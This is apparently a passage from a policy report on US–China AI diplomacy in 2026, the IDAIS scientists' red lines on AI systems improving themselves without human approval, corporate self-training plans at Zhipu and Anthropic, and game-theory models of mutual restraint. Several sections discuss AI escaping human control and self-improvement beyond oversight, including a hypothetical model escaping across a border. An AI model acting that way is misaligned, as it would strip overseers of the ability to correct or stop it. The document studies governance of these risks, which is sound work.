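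Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the Trump–Xi summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said of regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control". According to the Chinese account of the talks, he suggested that the two sides jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

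Each government had also suspected that warnings about AI served the other's interests. In the weeks before the summit, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for tighter regulation and cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears for humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China compete, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media treated Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments later softened their language. If officials think a limit on AI research is a rival's trick, a statement signed by scientists from both countries is one of the few things that might persuade them otherwise, because scientists have no obvious reason to join a plot against their own country.

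### Two accounts of Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the American plans for the next meeting. He said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could help with a red line on self-improvement, since two regulators who measure models' skill at AI research in the same way are less likely to accuse each other of cheating. Bessent did not mention that skill, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that his plans included no promise to slow AI development.

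Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The two governments describe the guardrails differently.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of the rule he gave: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and left AI to pick every target, that would break the first version but probably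 not the last, because a human launched the operation.

In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. His statement covers civilian AI as well as weapons, so it could include a model that trains its successor. But Xinhua reports it only as something Xi said the countries should do. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

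Together, the accounts are evidence of an agreement on military decisions, which Bessent announced, and of China wanting something broader, but not of a joint rule on how companies develop AI. Trump rejected global regulation the same day because it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Even a clear promise of human control would leave open most of what the Beijing sentence tried to settle, because it would commit a government to a result without requiring anyone to take the step of giving approval. A government could sincerely believe that its companies control their models while those companies let AI do all the work on the next model, and it would find out it was wrong only when control failed.

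Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to computing power by tightening its rules on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had recommended much the same combination of talks and chip restrictions in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and thinks only a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations.

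This argument has some merit, because a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from an agreement that holds everyone back. But Chinese leaders could just as easily conclude that American talk of safety is part of an effort to keep the lead, and spend more on their own chips. Bessent himself reported few Chinese orders for the best chip that China is still allowed to buy, and said this was because China is trying to build its own. If China succeeds, Washington will have lost leverage that it might have traded for a limit on automated research. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

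### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. It creates a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework under which their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

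The scientists' plans relied on a national authority that could refuse a developer whose proof of safety was poor. The American government has said it will not take on that role.

The government's access before release also comes late. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it for AI research the next day and plans to release it on 1 August. The government's 30 days of access would begin on 2 July, after the model had spent four months helping to build its successor. If officials then found a serious fault, the order would give them no legal power to intervene in that work or stop the release.

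Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not say what officials should test for during those 30 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is only consulted. The Center has its own agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

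The confusion matters for any agreement with China. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy to reduce risk. In China, responsibility is similarly scattered among ministries, security services and the army. Before Washington and Beijing could share authority over successor models, each would have to decide which of its own agencies had that authority.

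Congress and some states are less opposed to compulsory rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would define the most powerful systems by the computing used to train them. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights and events involving loss of control, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP. Unlike the agreements between Washington and Beijing, these state laws bind companies, but the duty to report a loss of control begins only after it has happened.

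### What Chinese officials say about control

Xi's call in Shenzhen followed similar statements. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. He also wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That goes further than anything Trump has accepted, because it suggests common rules rather than only talks. Wang did not say what the rules would forbid or who would enforce them.

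The most specific Chinese language on self-improvement comes from TC260, the technical committee that drafts China's national cybersecurity standards. Its safety framework warns about recursive self-improvement and has a separate tier for advanced systems, at around 10²⁶ operations of training computation, according to GCSP. Such a framework guides developers and the officials who write later standards, but it does not require developers to get consent before a training run.

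A threshold of this size is also poorly suited to the danger it is meant to flag. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year would be in the tier, but next year a rival could match it with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. AI that speeds up research would bring such methods sooner, so the threshold would go out of date fastest when regulators most needed it. GCSP accepts that governments would have to review the number as algorithms improve.

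At international meetings, China has put more weight on development. Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Xinhua, 2026), which China issued as chair, begins its recommendations with innovation, the use of AI across industry, open source and data. It mentions that AI's "continuous iterations" raise questions about ethics, data security and regulation. On open source, it recommends that governments respect "the independent choices of enterprises". This is hard to reconcile with the legal compact proposed in London, under which a developer might have to delay publishing a model's weights.

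Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement at the conference to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. The United States has been gathering its own group, and at a June summit on supply chains for chips and AI, it and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. The scientists' international body would need the trust of both powers to check them, and an organisation that either one has built for its own partners would start at a disadvantage.

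### The United Nations and other governments

All 193 UN member states had seats at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is a bad sign for a global limit on self-improvement, because most governments have no company that could cross it and would rather talk about access. They might accept a limit in exchange for a share of the benefits, which the Beijing signatories had promised them. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

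Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has come closer to the subject than any other official. In September he asked countries to press AI companies to limit self-improvement immediately. But he speaks for his office and cannot commit any state, and he asked for pressure on companies rather than a power to refuse their training runs.

GCSP argues that governments are converging anyway, through separate national rules. It finds the strongest agreement on testing dangerous models before release, and notes that South Korea also uses a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations. The argument is sound for hacking and biological weapons, where most of the harm comes after release, but weaker for self-improvement, because a company can cross that line without releasing anything. GCSP also ranks loss of control as the most disputed of the four dangers it lists, and supports the proposals of a research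 group whose report was about to come out.

| Official act or text | Does it deal with self-improvement? | Does anyone have to approve a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Biden–Xi understanding**, November 2024 | No | No; people decide on nuclear weapons |
| **Misuse protocol**, announced May 2026 | No | No |
| **US executive order**, June 2026 | No; mainly cybersecurity | No; it rejects licensing |
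| **World AI Cooperation Organization**, July 2026 | Not among its announced goals | No |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel**, September 2026 | Only if a case counts as an incident | No; a warning comes afterwards |
| **UN human rights chief's appeal**, September 2026 | Yes | No; states would press companies |
| **Shenzhen summit**, November 2026 | Xi's call for human control could include it | No; people take part in military decisions |
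| **TC260 framework**, China | Yes, as a warning | No |
| **California and New York laws** | Only through reports of incidents | No |

### From the dialogues to official acts

Showing that a dialogue influenced a government requires evidence that officials got an idea there and acted differently because of it. The case of the seismic stations in Kazakhstan came close to that standard. For AI, most of the evidence shows only that officials had contact with the dialogues.

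Contact between the dialogues and governments is well documented. IDAIS participants met officials or policymakers in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and the organisers of the company meetings in Geneva briefed three governments in advance. But no published ministry document cites the Beijing statement as a reason for a decision.

In October, Wang Yi met John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, both private citizens, who said they hoped the two countries would cooperate more on AI. The meeting is little evidence that the visitors influenced what Wang said about human control. Xi had already spoken of human control in Washington a month earlier, and the phrase is older than IDAIS's first statement. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published about two weeks before the Ditchley announcement in October 2023, asked developers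 to keep AI under human control.

The Singaporean official who signed in Venice and the two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology who signed in Shanghai are among the participants whose jobs let them influence policy directly. In July 2026 the Academy launched an international initiative to pool tools for evaluating AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Venice scheme would need such tools for its early-warning thresholds. But evaluating technology is part of the Academy's ordinary work, and it might well have launched the initiative even if its staff had not attended.

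Bengio has the most prominent position among them. After leading the report commissioned at Bletchley, he now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first annual report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Governments therefore hear an assessment close to that of IDAIS from a body they set up themselves. But the co-chairs deliberately left out policy recommendations, including the scientists' remedy, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

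The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best evidence that the dialogues had influence inside China. The Carnegie Endowment called it a victory for Chinese experts. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose people had signed the IDAIS statements. Because the same people were involved in both, coincidence is unlikely. How much the foreign meetings contributed is less clear. Other countries had founded safety institutes, so China needed a counterpart, and these experts already had influence at home before the Ditchley meeting.

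The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI-enabled weapons, which were separate from IDAIS, are another plausible case of influence. Their subject closely matches that of the presidents' 2024 rule, and their participants had the kind of access that mattered in the Cold War. The United States had already adopted the same rule as policy in 2022. The experts could therefore have made a difference mainly by helping Beijing accept it, but no public record shows that they did.

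The only evidence that the dialogues influenced the 2026 agreements is the order of events. The London statement on non-state attackers came in April and Bessent's protocol in May, but both followed the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Trump and Xi discussed how to stop bad actors from exploiting such models, a problem they did not need scientists to point out. The incident channel resembles part of the Venice plan, but governments have had crisis hotlines since the 1960s, and the summer's incidents gave them a reason to want one for AI.

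The content of the agreements is stronger evidence than their timing of whether the scientists influenced them. Some of the scientists' proposals were distinctive: human approval for self-improvement, market access only for countries that pass an audit, safety cases for models past a threshold, and a third of research budgets for safety. If an official text contained one of these, it would be reasonable to suspect a connection. The agreements between Washington and Beijing contain none of them. The only ideas they share with the scientists' statements are general ones, such as human control and warning each other of accidents, which officials could have taken from many places.

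The dialogues may still have had a subtler effect. Ya-Qin Zhang may be right that governments use the statements as a reference, and the meetings may have made it more respectable for a Chinese official to mention loss of control. It could take years to find out, as it did in the Soviet case, where historians learned only years after the treaty how Soviet scientists had argued about missile defences and who had listened.

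## What the signatures show about shared approval of successor models

Official records contain so little evidence of influence that any case for shared approval has to rest largely on the signatures. The strength of that case depends on who signed, how they came to be invited, and what they risked or gave up by signing.

### Who signed

IDAIS lists most signatories' posts for the first four meetings. The table counts people by their employer's country and by the first post listed. "State-linked" means public agencies, intergovernmental bodies and laboratories that governments run or back. It also includes two former office-holders, Fu Ying (counted under China) and Mary Robinson (once president of Ireland). The category is imprecise, since China's leading universities are also public.

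| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All signatories** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| North America | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Europe | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Singapore, or no employer listed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **By role** | | | | |
| Academic | 13 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| State-linked | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-profit, other or not listed | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

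Another published version of the lists adds Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum at Ditchley and Beijing, which is why some counts for Beijing come to 25. It also adds Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song at Venice. The table leaves out the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, where Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again.

The 106 signatures in the table came from 58 people, about half of whom signed only once. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield are on all four lists, as is Ya-Qin Zhang if the longer Venice list is right. Two-thirds of those who signed in Shanghai had signed before.

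Signatories from companies were the least likely to sign again. Of the seven, only Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tian Tian, who runs the Chinese company RealAI, signed twice. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, the two signatories from large developers who accepted the red line on self-improvement, did not sign the later statements. The core group that kept signing therefore consists of professors and organisers, who don't approve training runs.

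The Chinese side was also closer to government. Of the 14 state-linked people, ten were Chinese and none were American. The signatures can therefore provide some evidence of what the Chinese government tolerates, but hardly any about the US government.

### How people came to be in the room

IDAIS describes its purpose as bringing scientists together "to mitigate extreme risks from AI", which mostly attracts people who already take such risks seriously. Even if only one in five senior AI researchers in each country worried about losing control of AI, an organiser could fill a room with them and get a unanimous text. Unanimity at IDAIS is therefore not evidence of how common the worry is.

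Eight of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked for one of the three host organisations, and it would have been strange for them to reject their own meeting's statement.

IDAIS does not publish the number of participants who declined to sign. It names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, but he is not on the list of signatories. He may have objected to the text, lacked permission to sign or preferred to leave signing to his staff, two of whom signed. His absence alone is weak evidence of disagreement, but the consensus would look weaker if ten attendees had declined.

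The same people also appear in other texts. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Hu Naying, Ong Chen Hui, Sebastian Hallensleben and Saad Siddiqui, all of whom had signed in Venice or Shanghai. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* has Gleave, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Tang Jie of Zhipu among its first names. To some extent one group is writing these documents, so a concern that appears in several of them was not necessarily reached by several groups separately.

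Given these objections, the signatures show only that respected experts in both countries, including some whom the Chinese government trusts, could agree on a sentence that would restrict the most valuable work in their field. Nobody could be sure before March 2024 that such an agreement was possible.

### Zhipu's signature and its business plan

Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines as chief executive of Zhipu, which now also uses the name Z.ai. In August 2026 the company's managers described their next flagship model as "fully self-training". The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) that they meant a model that could handle every phase of training and evolve on its own. They saw the main difficulty as getting the model to judge when to stop training and to correct its own mistakes.

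The company put money behind the plan in September. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion, net of costs, and would spend roughly 60% of that on the next generation of its GLM models, the self-training system and the computing for both. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, which reports the notice, gives its definition of full self-training: each generation of GLM trains in environments that the previous generation built, forming a loop of recursive self-improvement. The loop has three parts:

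- **Data.** Models generate training material by playing against themselves, and other models and automatic checks filter it. People inspect samples.
- **Environments.** Agents turn real tasks into practice exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
- **Infrastructure.** The model helps to speed up the software that trains and runs it.

The version in the notice would probably not cross the Beijing line. People still check some of the data, and the model only "assists" with the infrastructure, so engineers evidently still do part of the work. The version that managers described in August would cross it, on the natural reading of the sentence, because a model that trains itself from beginning to end has no human assistance. Neither version exists yet. 字母榜 points out that no company has claimed to achieve full self-training and that in practice people still set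 the goals and limits.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed both the Global Call and the Venice statement, which refers back to the Beijing red lines. Yet *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

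This is not necessarily hypocrisy. A personal signature does not bind a firm, and the signatories in Beijing asked governments to impose a rule on every developer. They did not promise that their own employers would stop first. Someone can sincerely want such a rule and still keep pace with competitors until it exists. But the notice is much better evidence of what Zhipu will do, because investors can demand to know how the company used their money, while its chief executive's signature gives nobody the right to demand anything of it.

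### Anthropic and its critics

Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, a post that gave him no evident power to commit the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

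The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic's own statements are good evidence that it is pursuing automated research. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the document the company filed before selling shares. In it, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Such filings have to disclose risks, so the second passage may be both a warning and a boast. Either way, the company expected to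 reach that point soon and was not planning to stop.

The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic to be stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a competing proposal, and weaker in others. He doubted that Anthropic's bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

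Anthropic had answered similar criticism two months earlier, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a competitor would be more careful, but it doesn't address Coxon's objection to taking the gamble at all. The policy also no longer contains the unilateral commitment to pause.

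Anthropic's better defence is the position it took in June, when it wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) admits he is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than a competitor. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he thinks Anthropic's leaders have not.

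Employees' opinions have not determined what Anthropic does either. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The company sold its shares two months later. If a senior employee's public warning does not slow a developer down, a colleague's signature on a scientists' statement probably won't either.

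The quarrel also divided people who had signed the same statement. Max Tegmark and Bowman both signed in Shanghai, and sixteen months later Tegmark signed the attack on Bowman's employer. Another critic, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had also signed in Shanghai. He had a competing interest, since the Shanghai list also gives him as an adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes the wider dispute as an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. All these people think uncontrolled self-improvement is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a developer may continue until its competitors stop. None of the dialogues' statements answers that question.

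### What a signature reveals about a government

Even if a signature is weak evidence about an employer, it might still be useful evidence about a government, especially when the signatory has official connections. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong that evidence might be.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outside observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a government is willing to accept limits on self-improving AI. The observer also thinks a well-connected scientist from that country has a 90% chance of signing a statement calling for limits if the government is willing, and a 60% chance if it is unwilling. The second figure is still high because letting a scientist sign has almost no downside for the government and makes it look responsible.

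Now imagine 100 such governments. Twenty are willing, and in 18 of those the scientist signs. Eighty are unwilling, and in 48 of those the scientist signs as well. That makes 66 signatures, of which 18 come from willing governments:

18 ÷ (18 + 48) = 27%

The signature has raised the observer's estimate that the government is willing from 20% to 27%, but the government is still much more likely to be unwilling.

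The estimate depends most on the 60% chance that an unwilling government would tolerate the signature. If the scientists signed something that such a government would rarely tolerate, say 10% of the time, only eight of the 80 unwilling governments would allow a signature, and the estimate would rise to 69%. A statement that would require a government to give something up is therefore much stronger evidence than one that everybody can accept. With the original numbers, a scientist's refusal to sign would lower the estimate from 20% to about 6%. A Chinese boycott of the dialogues would have been stronger evidence against cooperation than Chinese participation is in favour of it.

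If the same government lets the same professor sign for the same reason each time, the later signatures add hardly any evidence to the first. It would therefore be a mistake to repeat the calculation for each new statement, which would give 65% after five signings by treating them as independent evidence.

American officials do not decide what a Berkeley professor may sign, so the professor is about as likely to sign whether or not Washington is willing, and the estimate stays at 20%. Chinese authorities have more influence over their experts. A Chinese signature is more informative about Beijing's willingness if the authorities would stop one they disliked, but less informative if they encourage signatures for the sake of appearances.

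### When restraint pays

Even a government willing to hold back may not do so, because its best choice depends on what the other government does. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number for how much a player values it.

*Illustrative example.* Two states must each decide whether to restrain automated AI research or to race. These are the values for one of them, and the other's are the same:

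| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome here, because a state that races alone gains a lead but may lose control of what it builds. Restraint alone is the worst. Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when

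4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

A state in this position wants to cooperate but needs to be fairly confident that the other state will too. If its confidence is 27%, as in the first example, restraint is worth about 1.1 and racing about 2.3, so it races. If the other state is in the same position and reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4 by cooperating.

If racing alone is worth 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be as good only if *p* were at least 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The state therefore races even if it is certain that the other will hold back.

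Dialogue can help in the first game because the obstacle is mistrust. Scientists who meet every year can explain what their side fears and correct the other side's assumption that their country will race regardless. In the second game, trust if anything makes things worse, since a state that is sure the other will hold back can be sure of getting ahead by racing.

Solving the second game requires changing the payoffs, for example through penalties. If losing access to foreign markets lowers a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3, the first game returns, which is roughly what the Beijing signatories hoped their market penalty would do. Verification also helps, because if a state can detect cheating early and resume its own work, being left alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. In the first game, that reduces the confidence it needs from two-thirds to a half. Scientists can draft such measures in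 their dialogues, but governments have to carry them out. Scientists can also affect the payoffs more directly by persuading a government that a lead in dangerous AI is worth less than it thinks, much as American physicists changed the minds of some Soviet colleagues about missile defences.

So it matters which game the two countries are in. Martin compares the American developers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, which is, strictly speaking, the second game, but the mistrust he describes belongs to the first. He also gives reasons to suspect that the developers gain more from racing than their leaders admit. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown in September, and AI stocks fell that week. AI investment may reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a government that restrained its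 developers would put the wider economy at risk as well as their profits.

The evidence on the two governments is mixed. Leaders who speak of human control may mean they would accept mutual restraint, but those who promise to win are describing a payoff closer to 5. Leaders may not have decided, and officials in the same government may disagree.

### The case against taking the consensus seriously

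A sceptic could call the signatures "cheap talk", the economists' term for communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker. Zhang Peng lost nothing visible by signing in Beijing, and Zhipu gave up no research. Cheap talk can help people whose interests already agree, as when two drivers signal who will go first, but it carries little information when one side would gain by misleading the other.

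Public statements do carry some risk, though, because they give critics a standard to apply later. Anthropic's critics could embarrass the company in November because its leaders had spent years warning about what it was building. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and the Future of Life Institute used those words against him. The criticism did not stop the share sale, so the risk is small.

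State influence is a greater concern on the Chinese side. Officials may approve what Chinese scientists sign, and participants who depend on the state for funding may avoid proposals that would embarrass it. The absence of any Chinese call for a foreign veto might reflect what Chinese experts think, or only what they can safely put in writing. Western participants also face pressure from employers and funders. The statements are therefore a better guide to what participants could safely say than to what they believed.

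The signatories may also have meant different things by risk. One may fear that AI will kill everyone, another that a foreign company will become too powerful, and a third that a system will behave unpredictably and embarrass its owner. All three can sign a sentence about human approval. A law can work even when people support it for different reasons, but those differences matter in cases the wording does not settle. Suppose Zhipu's self-training loop works and people check one training example in a thousand. A signatory who worries about extinction would probably call that a breach, while one who worries mainly about reliability might be content as long as the models perform well.

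Rivalry is the hardest objection to answer. If racing alone is worth 5 to either government, even sincere agreement among scientists cannot produce restraint. A sceptic can point out that the dialogues last produced a text with a clear line on self-improvement in 2024, before the technology was worth so much.

### The case for the dialogues

One of the better arguments for the dialogues is that they supplied the terms "early-warning threshold", "safety case" and "red line" in both languages. Two regulators need shared terms before they can compare their rules. This argument does not require the signatures to bind anyone. The terms are still too vague to enforce, but officials starting without them would have to agree on wording before they could negotiate the numbers.

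The signature lists offer some evidence of another benefit, personal trust. Seven people appear to have signed at each of the first four meetings, so they have had years to learn which of their counterparts exaggerate and which can get a message to a minister. If a frightening report about a Chinese model reached Washington, an official could ask someone like Russell to find out from Yao whether it was true. The answer could arrive sooner than one through an embassy, though it might be wrong or incomplete and the official would still need to check it. But the people who keep returning do not run the models, and most company participants came only once.

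The third argument is that governments sometimes act quickly after a disaster, and when they do, they use whatever proposals are ready. If a model trained mostly by AI agents escaped across a border, officials would have days to decide what each side must disclose and whether to suspend similar training runs elsewhere. The Venice proposals would give them a first draft, so they could spend that time filling in names, deadlines and legal powers.

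This last benefit cannot be observed until a crisis comes, so it is not evidence that the dialogues have already succeeded. But it makes them cheap insurance. The Safe AI Forum's known grants total a few million dollars at most, while Zhipu alone set aside roughly HK$23.5 billion, or about $3 billion, for its next models, self-training and computing. The dialogues would be worth their price even if they had only a small chance of speeding up one important agreement. They would be a bad bargain only if governments used them as a reason not to negotiate, and there is no sign of that so far.

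### Which kind of approval the texts support

The texts give the least support to leaving approval with the company. The Beijing sentence alone would allow it, but the same signatories wanted developers to register their models and prove them safe, and participants in the other early meetings also wanted someone outside the company to examine the evidence. The later actions of Zhipu and Anthropic strengthen the case for outside review. Both companies include people who understand the danger, but both also answer to investors who expect rapid progress.

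National approval has the best support. At Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, people from both countries accepted that a domestic regulator should judge a developer's proof of safety. They did not go as far as endorsing an explicit licence for each successor model before training starts, though that would be a natural extension of what they wrote. Almost none of the signatories would have to run the system. None is listed as holding a post in an American government agency, and the Chinese state-linked signatories came mostly from laboratories and research institutes.

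How far the signatures support shared approval depends on how much sharing the term implies. The signatories clearly wanted common standards and outside inspection of national regulators, so they accepted that one country has a legitimate interest in how another supervises its developers. They did not propose giving one country the power to delay or refuse a particular training run in another. Some may have privately favoured such a power and left it out to keep the text acceptable, while others may have opposed it, so the omission can't count as support.

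A future dialogue could learn more by asking for something between the two. For example, participants might try to agree that each government should notify the other before a training run in which AI does most of the work. That would not give anyone a veto, but it would require governments to know what their companies are doing and to tell a rival. An unwilling government would therefore be less likely to let its experts sign, which would lower the 60% in the first example and make the signatures stronger evidence than those on another general call for human control.
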